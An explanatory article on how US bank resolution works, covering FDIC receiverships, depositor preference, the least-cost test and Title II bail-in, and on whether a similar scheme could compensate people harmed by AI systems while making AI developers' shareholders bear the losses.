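# Bank resolution: how shareholders bear losses while depositors are protected, and whether the same structure could serve victims of AI harm

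## What happens to owners, creditors and depositors when a bank fails

Bank resolution is a public authority's procedure for dealing with a failing bank outside ordinary bankruptcy. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, nearly always handles it. The FDIC takes control of the bank, looks for a healthy bank to buy the business, and gives customers access to their insured money, generally by the next business day. Shareholders usually end up with nothing, and the executives who contributed to the failure lose their jobs. Many other countries built similar procedures after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Smith (2026), who heads resolution at the Bank of England, recalls in *Planning to fail* that governments rescued large banks with public money during that crisis because they felt they had no choice.

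Bank resolution protects a bank's customers without protecting its owners. If an AI system caused more damage than private insurers could cover, a government might similarly want to compensate the people harmed without rescuing the company's shareholders. Whether the banking model could achieve this depends on how it works and on how banks differ from other companies.

### A bank's balance sheet

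Banks run mostly on borrowed money. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, divides a bank's balance sheet into uses and sources of funds. The uses are its assets, such as loans to households and firms, government bonds, cash and buildings. The sources are its debts (deposits, bonds, loans from other banks) and its capital, meaning the bank's own funds. Most capital is equity, the shareholders' stake, which is the money they paid the bank for shares plus the profits it has kept. The two sides must balance, so equity equals what would be left of the assets if the bank paid all its debts.

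A made-up bank shows what follows when loans go bad (figures in millions of dollars):

| | At the start | After losing 5 | After losing 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 95 | 88 |
| Owed to depositors and other lenders | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Equity | 8 | 3 | −4 |

A $5 million loss costs the shareholders more than half their stake and costs nobody else anything. A $12 million loss wipes the shareholders out and leaves the bank owing $4 million more than it has. The shareholders do not have to make up the difference, because under limited liability, the rule that governs nearly all modern companies, they can lose only the value of their shares. The rest of the loss falls on the people the bank owes, or on whoever has promised to protect them.

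Capital is a source of funding for a bank, and the bank has already lent most of it out. Farag and colleagues therefore warn against speaking of banks "holding" capital, as if it were cash in a vault. A bank can cover ordinary bad debts through the interest it charges, and its equity absorbs losses it did not price in. If a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default, it can break even by charging slightly more than 5% interest.

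A secured creditor has a claim on particular property, called collateral, and can recover its money from the sale of that property, while an unsecured creditor has only the bank's promise to pay. A deposit is a loan to the bank, and most depositors are unsecured creditors. US law gives them priority over the bank's other unsecured creditors when a failed bank's assets are paid out, a rule known as depositor preference.

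A bank can fail in two ways. It is balance-sheet insolvent when it owes more than it owns, as in the last column of the table. It is cash-flow insolvent when it cannot pay a debt that has come due, even if its assets are worth more than its debts on paper. Banks are prone to the second kind of failure because they take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years. If too many customers want their money at once, the bank has to sell assets quickly at poor prices. Those sales cause losses that reduce its equity, and doubts about its equity lead more customers to withdraw their money.

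US regulators therefore don't wait for the equity to run out. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* (2025), the agency that chartered a bank typically closes it when it is insolvent, critically undercapitalized or unable to meet withdrawals. A bank is critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity is 2% of its assets or less, and regulators must generally close it within 90 days. The bank in the table would reach that threshold after losing about $6.1 million, when it still had almost $2 million of equity.

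### Why banks have their own insolvency law

When an ordinary American company cannot pay its debts, it usually files for bankruptcy itself. The filing immediately bars creditors from collecting. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee then sells the company's assets and pays creditors in order of rank. Under Chapter 11, the company stays in business while it negotiates a debt restructuring plan, which a court must confirm. Either process can take years.

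An airline can survive bankruptcy because its passengers keep flying while its lenders wait. A bank's customers are its lenders, and the debts that bankruptcy would freeze are the balances they use to pay wages and rent. The United States once handled failed banks this way. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026), a law review article on the resolution of large financial firms, reports that in the half century or so before the FDIC existed, unwinding a failed bank took about six years and depositors got back only a fraction of their money. Depositors who knew this had good reason to withdraw everything at the first rumor, so the slow procedure made runs more likely, and the runs brought down more banks.

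Zhang gives a second reason, which concerns borrowers. Local loan officers know things about a business that aren't in its credit file, such as whether its owner is reliable or its main customer is in trouble. A sudden closure destroys that knowledge, and firms in the area may struggle to borrow elsewhere.

The government also has its own money to protect. Carpenter and Contino (2023), in *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*, a report for Congress, trace the special regime for failed banks partly to the threat that failures pose to the Treasury, which backs deposit insurance. The savings and loan crisis of 1985–1995, in which 1,043 mortgage-lending institutions failed, cost taxpayers $124 billion.

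The resulting law takes most decisions away from courts and creditors. Regulators, rather than the bank's managers or creditors, decide whether a bank is insolvent, and they can seize it without notice or a hearing. They then appoint a receiver, the body that takes control of a failed firm, sells or transfers its assets and pays its creditors in the order set by law. As receiver, the FDIC acquires the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. It also rules on creditors' claims. A creditor whose claim it rejects can then go to court, but no court may order the FDIC to stop a sale. These rules allow the FDIC to close a bank on a Friday and reopen the business on Monday.

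Giving the FDIC so much power has drawbacks. Hynes and Walt (2010), in *Why Banks Are Not Allowed in Bankruptcy*, point out that problems inside the agency may keep it from getting the best price for a failed bank's assets. They add that when a very large bank with complicated debts fails, the FDIC may not be the one that gains or loses from the sale, which weakens the case for putting it in charge. They still conclude that it should run most bank resolutions.

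The special regime also applies only to the bank itself. A bank's parent company normally goes through ordinary bankruptcy. Lubben (2018) notes in *A Functional Analysis of SIFI Insolvency* that this was the case for Lehman Brothers Holdings and the parent of Washington Mutual, which both filed for bankruptcy in 2008.

An insured deposit is the part of a deposit that the FDIC's insurance fund guarantees, up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per ownership category (a joint account counts separately from an individual one). Subrogation means taking over the legal claim of someone you have paid. If a customer had $200,000 in a failed bank, the FDIC makes sure the customer gets the full amount and takes over the customer's claim against the bank. It then collects what it can from the sale of the bank's assets, alongside any depositors whose balances exceeded the limit. The customer doesn't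 have to wait for the sale or file a claim.

This system developed in response to successive crises. Roughly 9,000 US banks failed in the four years before Congress created the FDIC in 1933. Insurance began on January 1, 1934, with a limit of $2,500. Zhang counts only 312 bank failures from then through the end of 1939, and 3,520 in total since 1933. According to the FDIC, no depositor has lost insured money in any of them. In 1991, during the savings and loan crisis, Congress required the FDIC to choose whichever resolution method costs the insurance fund least, and in 1993 it adopted national depositor preference. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the FDIC orderly liquidation authority, the power to take over large financial companies that are not banks. In 2014 the European Union adopted rules for bail-in, which restores a failing bank's capital by writing down its debts or turning them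 into shares.

### The reinsurer's dilemma

Suppose a government sets up a public reinsurance scheme that pays for AI losses above what private insurance covers and sets conditions the developer must meet. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and Trout has argued elsewhere that the government could charge premiums for insuring disasters too large for the private market. Suppose also that a developer breaks a condition, say by skipping a required safety test, and its system then causes enormous harm. What should the scheme do?

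A private insurer might refuse to pay. Trout lists such refusals among insurers' normal tools against moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The threat makes sense when a company insures its own warehouse against fire, because the company that broke the rules goes without the money. But liability insurance is meant to compensate strangers whom the policyholder has injured, and they had no part in the skipped test and no way of knowing about it. If the public scheme refuses to pay, they can only sue the developer for whatever it has.

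If the scheme instead paid the victims without imposing losses on the developer's owners, the owners would keep their company and the money they saved by skipping the test. Other developers would see this and have much less reason to meet the safety conditions.

Refusal does more damage because the developer often could not pay its victims itself. Trout calls an injurer judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Such a firm also has too little reason to be careful. If a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. Limited liability caps the owners' loss at $10 billion, so their expected loss is only $100 million. A $300 million precaution that removed the danger would cost far less than the harm it was expected to prevent, but it would leave the owners $200 million worse off.

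Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find a strong judgment-proof effect and suggest that compulsory insurance can reduce it, because premiums turn a remote loss into a yearly cost. The economist T. Randolph Beard argued, however, that a firm close to insolvency may spend freely on precautions, since after an accident that money would have gone to victims anyway. The legal scholar Steven Shavell observed in reply that this matters less the rarer the accident, so it offers little reassurance about catastrophes.

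It is harder to say how many AI developers are judgment-proof. Trout asked which of them could absorb a sudden $20 billion liability on their mid-2025 finances. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors' willingness to put in more money after a disaster. These firms' finances were changing fast, so the assessments of individual companies are out of date. The $20 billion figure is the limit of private insurance, not an estimate of the worst case. Public reinsurance would exist to cover losses above it, and a large enough loss would exceed what any company could pay.

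Insured depositors get their money however badly the bank behaved. The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, takes over their claims, which rank ahead of the shareholders', and can sue directors and officers for gross negligence. A similar scheme for AI harm would pay victims first and then pursue the developer in their place. As of December 2026, no such scheme appears to be in force anywhere.

Applying this procedure to AI harm would not be simple. A bank's records show what it owes each depositor, but someone injured by an AI system has to prove both the harm and its cause. Shareholders of a failed bank also have little left to lose, because its equity is usually gone or nearly gone by the time it enters receivership. A developer that breaches its safety conditions may be financially healthy, in which case taking its owners' shares would be a penalty that needs its own legal basis. Banking law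 offers a partial precedent, since regulators may also seize a bank for misconduct, including willful violation of a final cease-and-desist order.

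## Closing a bank and paying its depositors

### Grounds for closure

A regulator needs a legal ground to close a bank. The U.S. Code's *Insurance Funds* section (12 U.S.C. 1821), which governs FDIC receiverships, lists thirteen. Most concern the bank's finances, and the bank doesn't have to be insolvent or critically undercapitalized already. A regulator can also act if losses are likely to use up nearly all the bank's capital and it has no reasonable prospect of rebuilding that capital without federal help. Other grounds concern conduct, such as hiding records from examiners or being convicted of money laundering, and apply even to a bank that could pay everyone it owes.

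The bank's board can also consent to the closure. Directors who consent in good faith are not liable to shareholders or creditors for doing so, which gives them less reason to refuse.

The agency that chartered a bank usually decides whether to close it. For a national bank or a federal savings association, that agency is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury. For a state bank, it is the state's banking department. Kansas regulators closed a small bank in July 2026 after continuing losses left it critically undercapitalized, as the law firm Orrick reported in *Kansas-based bank closes and enters FDIC receivership* (2026).

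If a state agency won't act, federal regulators can close the bank themselves, though they rarely do. According to the FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter in the agency's history of the 2008–2013 banking crisis, 489 banks failed in those years, and the FDIC and the Federal Reserve each used this power once. When the FDIC appoints itself receiver, the bank has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the FDIC. By the time the bank files, the FDIC is already in control and may have sold the business.

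### The search for a buyer

The FDIC usually spends weeks looking for a buyer before the public hears that a bank has failed. The search starts when the chartering agency warns the FDIC that a failure is possible. If the bank is short of capital, the process from preparation to closing generally takes 90 days or less.

According to the FDIC handbook, staff first go into the bank to collect details of its loans, deposits, contracts and computer systems. They also ask its board to let approved bidders inspect the books. Outside valuers then examine a sample of each type of loan to estimate what the loans would fetch in an immediate sale, and how much the FDIC would lose if it held them until they came due.

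The FDIC runs the sale in secret, since depositors who heard about it might rush to withdraw their money. It draws up a list of healthy banks, checks with their regulators that they are fit to bid, and has them sign confidentiality agreements. The bidders can then study the failing bank's records online, with customers' personal details removed. Meanwhile, the bank may be trying to raise capital or find its own buyer. If it succeeds, the FDIC calls off the sale.

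Bidders submit sealed bids, ideally one to two weeks before the closing date. A bid normally has two prices, a premium for gaining the bank's depositors as customers and a price for its assets, usually below their value in the bank's books. Bidders can offer to take all the deposits or only the insured ones, and this choice determines whether customers with more than $250,000 lose money.

The hurry and secrecy probably reduce what buyers will pay. Private mergers almost never move this fast, according to the FDIC history, and researchers studying other sales have found that sellers who supply better information get better prices. The FDIC rarely collects detailed loan data before a bank becomes critically undercapitalized. If the bank fails because of fraud or a run, the agency has far fewer than 90 days. There are also few bidders, because only an insured bank, or an investor that regulators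 have approved to open one, can take over deposits.

### Sale, bridge bank or payoff

The FDIC can sell the bank, run it temporarily, or close it and pay the insured depositors directly. It strongly prefers a sale. Of the 489 failures between 2008 and 2013, 463 ended in a sale and 26 in a payoff.

In a sale, formally called a purchase and assumption, a healthy bank takes over the deposits and buys some or all of the assets. The deposits usually exceed the value of the assets, so the FDIC pays the buyer the difference. If the buyer takes only cash and safe securities, the FDIC keeps the loans and sells them later. In a whole-bank sale, the buyer takes nearly everything.

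Whole-bank sales became hard to arrange in the financial crisis because nobody knew what the loans were worth. Buyers demanded such large discounts that the FDIC began offering to share future losses. Its history gives the example of a bank with $100 in assets, including $70 of loans, and $100 in insured deposits. A buyer agrees to take the bank if the FDIC pays it $7 immediately and covers 80% of any loan losses. If the loans bring in only $50, the loss is $20 and the FDIC pays another $16, for a total of $23.

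The FDIC estimated that 304 deals of this kind saved it $42 billion compared with payoffs. It made those estimates when it sold each bank, so they don't reflect later changes in asset prices. The case for loss sharing resembles the case for public reinsurance. A private firm must hold expensive capital against a large but unlikely loss, while the federal government can borrow or raise taxes if the loss occurs.

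A payoff happens when nobody bids for the bank, when every bid would cost the insurance fund more than liquidation, or when there is no time to arrange a sale. The FDIC pays insured depositors itself, generally by mailing checks on the Monday or Tuesday after a Friday failure. This disrupts customers more than a sale does. Their uncleared checks bounce, automatic payments stop, and borrowers lose their bank. But the FDIC gets more time to sell the assets and can advertise them publicly to buyers that aren't banks.

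Payoffs in 2008–2013 cost the FDIC 27.4% of the failed banks' assets. Sales with loss sharing cost 18.2%, and whole-bank sales without it cost 16.8%, leaving out Washington Mutual, a huge bank whose failure cost the FDIC nothing. A bank that nobody wants to buy is probably in worse shape to begin with, and studies of earlier failures found this kind of selection, so the figures don't prove that payoffs waste money.

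When a failed bank is worth selling but there has been no time to find a buyer, the FDIC creates a bridge bank, a temporary national bank that needs no capital of its own. The FDIC chooses all of its five to ten directors. The bridge bank can operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions. The FDIC can transfer the failed bank's deposits and good assets to it and leave the rest in the receivership.

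The FDIC used bridge banks for only three failures in 2008–2013. The first was IndyMac, a $30 billion California savings institution that failed suddenly in July 2008. Because of a gap in the law at the time, its bridge was technically a conservatorship, in which the FDIC runs an institution to preserve it. About 30,000 customers had deposits that might exceed the insurance limit, and they could not immediately withdraw all their money. Government control did not reassure people who were unsure whether their deposits were insured. Customers withdrew almost $3 billion in the two weeks after the FDIC took over, which probably made the business less valuable to a buyer.

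### The closing weekend

The chartering agency usually closes a bank on a Friday, after business hours. It revokes the bank's charter and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The entire bank enters receivership, and the parts the FDIC has sold then pass to the buyer.

The receiver takes over the shareholders' powers as soon as it is appointed, without a shareholder vote or any payment to shareholders. Shareholders can no longer elect directors or block a sale. The receiver can transfer any asset or debt without the consent of the other party to the contract, although a bank that takes over the business needs its own regulator's approval.

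The shareholders keep a claim to any money left after the FDIC has paid everyone else, but usually there is none. A separate rule bars the FDIC from using the insurance fund to benefit a failed bank's shareholders, except under the systemic risk exception, an emergency power to relax the usual limits on spending.

From this point on, the FDIC has two jobs, which the law treats as separate. As insurer, it makes sure insured depositors get their money. As receiver, it gathers and sells what the bank owned. Through subrogation, the FDIC as insurer then collects from the FDIC as receiver, whether the insurer has paid depositors directly or another bank has taken over their accounts.

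FDIC staff spend the weekend getting the bank ready to reopen. They take custody of the premises and records, post notices, bring the accounts up to date and divide the books between the buyer and the receivership. In its winter newsletter, the FDIC (2026) describes one team that checks every ledger balance against the original documents and another that works out which deposits are insured. Determining coverage can be slow because the insurance limit applies to each ownership category, so staff must find all of a customer's accounts and group them correctly. Trusts also have their own complicated rules.

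When a bank fails, most customers notice little besides the change of name. The FDIC (2026) announced on Friday, January 30, that Illinois regulators had closed Metropolitan Capital Bank & Trust, and that its only office would reopen the following Monday as a branch of First Independence Bank. A Philadelphia bank with $68 million in assets followed the same schedule in August, according to Orrick's *Philadelphia-based community bank closes, enters FDIC receivership* (2026). In both cases, depositors automatically became customers of the bank that took over.

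### Filing a claim against the receivership

Everyone the bank owes, including suppliers, landlords and people who were suing it when it failed, has to file a claim, except depositors. The receiver publishes a notice with a filing deadline at least 90 days away, repeats it about one and two months later, and mails it to every creditor in the bank's books. It generally rejects late claims, but it can accept one from someone who did not hear about the receivership in time if there is still money to distribute.

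The FDIC has 180 days to accept or reject a claim. If it rejects the claim or fails to answer, the claimant has 60 days to sue in federal court or ask for an administrative review. A claimant who does neither loses the claim for good. A person who was already suing the bank can continue the case, but must also file a claim with the FDIC. The FDIC can have the lawsuit paused for up to 90 days. If the claimant won a final judgment before the bank failed, the FDIC has to respect it.

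The receiver can also cancel contracts that it considers burdensome, such as an expensive office lease. The other party can usually claim only its direct losses, with nothing for lost profits, pain and suffering or punitive damages. (These limits apply to claims over canceled contracts, not to personal injury claims in general.)

As the receiver sells the remaining assets, it makes payments, called dividends, on accepted claims. The FDIC may pay uninsured depositors an advance dividend soon after the closing, based on what it expects to recover from the assets. The statute also lets it settle uninsured and unsecured claims with a single final payment, at a rate based on its average recoveries in past receiverships. Claimants paid this way get their money sooner, but they can't receive more if the bank's assets bring in more than average.

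The rest of the process can take many years. In June 2026 the FDIC gave notice that it was ending four receiverships and would pay final dividends only where money was available, according to PolicyRisk's *FDIC Quietly Closes Four Bank Receiverships* (2026). One of the banks, First National Bank of Nevada, had failed in 2008.

### The order of payment

Secured creditors collect from their collateral first. The receiver then uses the remaining money to pay everyone else in an order that 12 U.S.C. 1821(d)(11) fixes:

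1. The receiver's own expenses
2. Deposits, both insured and uninsured
3. Other general debts, such as unpaid bills, ordinary bonds and damages
4. Subordinated debts, which rank behind the general debts
5. Shareholders

The receiver must pay each class in full before the next one gets anything. If the money runs out partway through a class, every creditor in that class receives the same percentage of what it is owed. The insurance fund takes the place of the insured depositors in the second class, so it shares losses with the uninsured depositors in proportion to the size of their claims.

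A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million in assets on its books. It owes $800 million in insured deposits, $100 million in uninsured deposits and $50 million to other creditors, which leaves $50 million of equity. When it fails, its assets turn out to be worth only $850 million. For simplicity, this example assumes that the receiver has no expenses and no creditor holds collateral.

Deposits total $900 million, so $850 million covers 94.4% of them. The fund pays insured depositors their full $800 million and gets back $755.6 million, a loss of $44.4 million. Uninsured depositors lose $5.6 million. Other creditors and shareholders get nothing.

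Without depositor preference, the same $850 million would have to cover deposits and other debts together, a total of $950 million. Everyone in that larger group would receive 89.5%. The table compares the results (in millions of dollars):

| | Owed | Loss with depositor preference | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance fund, in place of insured depositors | 800 | 44.4 | 84.2 |
| Uninsured depositors | 100 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
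| Other creditors | 50 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Shareholders (book value of their stake) | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The total loss is $150 million with or without depositor preference, but preference moves $44.7 million of it from the fund and the uninsured depositors to the other creditors. Insured depositors are unaffected because the fund protects them in both cases. Preference mainly protects the fund, and therefore the other banks, which finance it through quarterly premiums that rise with the risks they take.

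Under the order of payment, shareholders receive nothing only if losses exceed the equity. If the assets had sold for $980 million, creditors would have received the $950 million they were owed, and shareholders would have received the remaining $30 million, minus expenses and any interest owed to creditors for the delay. The law doesn't confiscate shares as a punishment, even when a regulator has closed the bank for misconduct.

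No creditor can demand more than it would have received if the FDIC had liquidated the bank. In the example, the other creditors would have received nothing. Suppose a buyer wants to keep the bank's software supplier and agrees to pay its old bill of $5 million. The creditors owed the remaining $45 million have no right to the same treatment. The FDIC may also use its own money to make extra payments to some claimants if this reduces its losses, without owing the others anything more.

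### The least-cost test

Under the U.S. Code's *Corporation monies* section (12 U.S.C. 1823), the FDIC's method for resolving a failed bank must be "the least costly to the Deposit Insurance Fund of all possible methods." The FDIC therefore compares each bid with the others and with the cost of liquidation, and it can't choose a buyer simply because a sale would be convenient for customers.

Liquidating the bank in the example would cost the fund $44.4 million. Suppose a buyer offers to take all $900 million of deposits along with the assets, which are worth $850 million. Before counting any value in the customers and branches, it needs $50 million from the FDIC to break even. If it thinks they are worth $10 million, it can accept $40 million, and its bid wins because it costs the fund less than liquidation. The uninsured depositors then keep all their money. If it thinks they are worth only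 $3 million, it needs $47 million, and its bid loses. The FDIC then pays off the insured depositors, and the uninsured ones lose $5.6 million.

The buyer must value the business at more than $5.6 million to win, which is the amount uninsured depositors would lose in a liquidation. In general, a buyer who bids for all the deposits has to cover the uninsured depositors' share of the loss, because the bid spares them from bearing it.

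A bid for all the deposits also has to beat any bid for the insured deposits alone. Suppose a second buyer offers a $10 million premium for just the insured deposits. That money goes into the receivership and cuts the depositors' combined loss from $50 million to $40 million. The fund bears eight-ninths of the remaining loss, or $35.6 million, and uninsured depositors bear the other $4.4 million. The second bid therefore beats the first, even though both buyers value the business equally.

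Under this test, the FDIC considers only the fund's losses. In the example, accepting the losing $47 million bid would have cost the fund $2.6 million more than a liquidation but saved uninsured depositors $5.6 million. Together they would have lost $47 million instead of $50 million, but the law doesn't allow the FDIC to make that trade. Regulators can set the test aside under the systemic risk exception, as they did in 2023 to protect all depositors at two failed banks.

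The FDIC has some room for judgment. It must estimate what assets will sell for over several years, and the result can depend on those estimates. It may reject a low-cost bid if the deal is unworkable or would create an unsafe bank. According to the FDIC history, it may also liquidate a bank even when a sale would cost less.

### Two failures in 2026

US bank failures in 2026 were mostly small. The first four together cost the insurance fund an estimated $123.6 million, according to Dodd Frank Update's *FDIC reports fourth bank failure this year, second in July* (2026). Then on November 27, the OCC closed United Fidelity Bank of Evansville, Indiana, at an estimated cost to the fund of $1.83 billion.

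At the end of September, United Fidelity had assets of $5.9 billion and owed depositors $5.4 billion. *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years* (Percival, 2026) reports that it was the largest US bank to fail since April 2024. The OCC found that the bank was in an unsafe or unsound condition and would probably be unable to pay its depositors. The OCC had criticized the bank's governance, capital planning and liquidity three years earlier, but neither the OCC nor the bank has explained what caused the failure. In October 2020, United Fidelity had taken over the deposits of First City Bank of Florida, which had also failed (FDIC, 2020).

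First Citizens Bank won the auction. EconoTimes's *U.S. Regulators Close United Fidelity Bank; FDIC Estimates $1.83 Billion Cost* (2026) reports that First Citizens bought about $5.9 billion of assets at a discount of $2.6 billion, assumed $4.5 billion of deposits and paid no premium for them. The deposits therefore exceeded the discounted value of the assets by about $1.2 billion, a gap that the FDIC would normally fill with cash.

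First Citizens took on $4.5 billion of deposits, only 83% of the September total, although the FDIC described it as taking substantially all of them. The deal left out certain brokered deposits, which intermediaries place with banks on behalf of savers, and some other accounts. Buyers seldom want brokered deposits, because the savers have no real connection to the bank. In 2008–2013, buyers took on 97% of other deposits but only 20% of brokered ones. When a buyer leaves brokered deposits behind, the FDIC pays the insured portion itself. Customers whose accounts moved to First Citizens kept their full balances, including anything above $250,000.

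Uninsured depositors had less protection when Georgia regulators closed Community Bank and Trust in LaGrange on May 1. The buyer took over substantially all of the insured deposits but not the uninsured ones, according to Orrick's *FDIC oversees deposit transfer after Georgia regulator takes possession of state-chartered bank* (2026). The bank had reported $288 million in assets and $268 million in deposits at the end of 2025, and about $27 million of the deposits exceeded the insurance limit. The FDIC estimated that the failure would cost the fund $97 million.

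Published accounts of the failure do not give the amount that uninsured depositors have received, but the order of payment allows a rough estimate because these depositors should lose the same percentage as the fund. The fund's $97 million loss is 40% of the roughly $241 million in insured deposits. At that rate, uninsured depositors would eventually recover about 60 cents on the dollar and lose about $11 million in total. The actual figure could differ considerably, since the deposit totals were four months old when the bank closed and some large depositors may have withdrawn their money before then.

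Both failures cost the fund about a third of the bank's assets, so the Georgia bank wasn't in much worse condition than the other. Its depositors likely fared worse because no offer for all of its deposits was high enough to pass the least-cost test. An uninsured depositor's savings can therefore depend on how much another bank wants the failed bank's customers.

### Damages claims against a failed bank

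The order of payment gives no special priority to people whom the bank has harmed. If a bank's van injures a pedestrian a month before the bank fails, the pedestrian's claim for damages belongs to the third class, along with the claims of unpaid suppliers and ordinary bondholders. Winning the lawsuit before the failure would settle how much the bank owed, but would not move the claim ahead of the depositors' claims.

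General creditors "typically incur losses in the total amount of the claim," according to the FDIC handbook, which doesn't give a figure for how often they receive anything. The fund shares the second class with uninsured depositors, and it must recover everything it paid to protect insured deposits before general creditors get anything. They can therefore expect nothing whenever a liquidation would leave the fund with a loss.

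Such losses are normal. The median failure in 2008–2013 cost the FDIC 23.6% of the bank's assets. Washington Mutual was an exception. Its failure cost the fund nothing, so general creditors might still recover something. If the FDIC's estimates for 2026 are right, people with damages claims against United Fidelity or the Georgia bank will receive nothing from either receivership.

Timing can greatly affect a claim's rank. If the receiver signs a contract after the takeover and then breaks it, a final judgment for damages counts as one of the receiver's expenses and ranks first. A supplier's claim over a contract that the bank broke before the takeover ranks third.

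If a government applied these rules unchanged to AI developers, people injured by an AI system would be in the pedestrian's position rather than the depositors'. Depositors are safe because Congress gave them insurance and placed them ahead of other creditors. Injured people would need both protections, and they have a stronger case for them than most creditors who now share the pedestrian's rank. Bondholders can demand more interest or collateral for standing behind depositors, but injured people, like the pedestrian, never agreed to lend and had no chance to negotiate such terms.

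## Resolving a large firm by writing off shares and converting debt

The FDIC can sell a failed bank over a weekend only if another bank is large enough to buy it. United Fidelity had $5.9 billion in assets, but the largest American banking groups have trillions, and their subsidiaries operate under the laws of many countries. For firms of this size, US and European law allow bail-in, which keeps the business running with its former lenders as owners. Investors then supply the new capital that governments supplied in 2008.

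In the United States, the FDIC would put the parent company into receivership and move its business to a new company, whereas authorities in the European Union and Britain can keep the existing company and convert its debt into shares.

### Who must agree to use Title II

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gives the FDIC its orderly liquidation authority, covers financial companies other than insured banks. According to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), these include the parents of banks, other firms that the Federal Reserve supervises, and companies engaged mainly in financial activities. An AI developer would not qualify, so Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could resolve one this way.

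Bankruptcy remains the normal procedure even for the largest groups. They must regularly file plans, often called living wills, that show how they could go through bankruptcy without wider damage. Title II is a fallback for cases where bankruptcy would seriously harm the financial system, and nobody has yet used it.

Three authorities have to agree first. The Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC's board must each recommend the step by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury Secretary then decides, in consultation with the President. For a securities firm, the Securities and Exchange Commission takes the FDIC's place, and for an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office does.

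The Secretary must make seven findings. The most important are that the company is "in default or in danger of default," that its bankruptcy would seriously harm US financial stability, that no private rescue is available, and that using Title II would reduce the harm. A company is in danger of default if it is about to enter bankruptcy, is likely to lose nearly all its capital, owes more than it owns, or probably cannot pay its debts as they come due.

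If the company's board consents, the FDIC becomes receiver without a court hearing. If the board refuses, the Secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington, which has 24 hours to rule. The court can review only two of the seven findings, namely that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default. It can reject these findings only if they are arbitrary and capricious, meaning they have no reasonable basis. If it rejects either one, it must immediately give its reasons and let the Secretary correct and refile the petition. If the court does not rule against the government within 24 hours, the FDIC takes over.

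The court therefore cannot review whether bankruptcy would have damaged the financial system, although Title II exists to prevent that damage. The U.S. Treasury's *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform* (2018) recommended letting the court review all seven findings under the same lenient standard. It also suggested either a fuller challenge after the takeover or a stronger appeal. The short review has also drawn constitutional objections, but a longer one would give customers and lenders time to withdraw their money.

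### Terms the FDIC must follow

Federal law (12 U.S.C. § 5386) sets conditions for every Title II resolution. The FDIC must act to protect financial stability, not to preserve the company. Shareholders can receive nothing until the FDIC has fully paid all other claims and repaid any government loans, and unsecured creditors must bear losses too. The FDIC must remove the managers and directors responsible for the failure, and it may not take an ownership stake. It can also recover some of the pay those managers have already received.

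The order of payment resembles the one for banks, but without a class for deposits, because a parent company does not take any:

1. The receiver's expenses
2. Money owed to the US government
3. Employees' wages, up to a limit
4. Contributions to employee benefit plans, up to a limit
5. General debts
6. Subordinated debts
7. Pay owed to senior executives and directors
8. Shareholders

A person with a damages claim against the parent would normally be in the fifth class, alongside its ordinary bondholders. Executives still owed salary or severance rank behind every other creditor.

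The FDIC may pay some creditors more than others of the same rank if this increases what creditors recover overall. The U.S. Treasury wanted to restrict these extra payments to suppliers whose services the company cannot do without. The FDIC has already ruled them out for shareholders and holders of long-term or subordinated debt. The power that remains would probably do little for injured people, since paying them in full rarely makes the business more valuable to its other creditors.

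### The Treasury credit line

A company that has just failed may be unable to borrow, even after the FDIC has restored its capital. Title II therefore lets the FDIC borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund, which works as a line of credit. The FDIC can lend the money to the failed company's successor or use the credit line to guarantee private loans, but it cannot use the fund to buy shares or cover losses.

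At first, the FDIC can borrow up to 10% of the failed company's last reported total assets. Within 30 days it must estimate what the assets are worth, and it can then borrow up to 90% of the value available for repayment. It needs a Treasury-approved repayment plan to exceed the initial limit or to keep the money for longer than 30 days. The interest rate includes a surcharge to encourage early repayment.

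These loans rank ahead of almost everything else the company owes, and the law forbids any loss to taxpayers. If the company's assets cannot cover the loans, the FDIC must charge other large financial firms for the shortfall, generally within five years. The charge varies with risk and applies to bank holding companies and certain other financial companies with at least $50 billion in assets.

Deposit insurance, by contrast, collects premiums from banks before any of them fails. A charge collected after a failure spares the industry from financing a fund that may never be needed, but only the surviving companies pay it. The company that caused the loss has paid nothing in advance, and its owners had no premium to remind them of the risk.

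### Putting only the parent company into receivership

The subsidiaries of a large banking group often share staff, computer systems and funding. If each entered its own insolvency proceeding, several courts and regulators would compete for the same resources, and services that the whole group relied on could stop. The FDIC therefore plans to put only the parent company into receivership and keep the important subsidiaries open, an approach it calls single point of entry.

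Suppose a bank has lost heavily on its loans. Its parent company has lent it money and can cancel part of that debt to restore the bank's capital. This moves the loss to the parent, which can no longer repay its own bondholders in full.

The FDIC then creates a bridge company and transfers nearly all of the parent's assets to it, including the shares in the subsidiaries. It leaves the claims of the parent's shareholders and long-term bondholders in the receivership. The bridge company owns the business but owes very little, so it starts with plenty of capital. The bank's customers can keep using their accounts because the bank itself never failed.

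The FDIC appoints the bridge company's board and chief executive, and keeps a list of vetted candidates for these jobs. It approves major decisions, such as which businesses to sell, while the new managers handle daily operations. Most other employees stay. The bridge company, like a bridge bank, can last up to five years.

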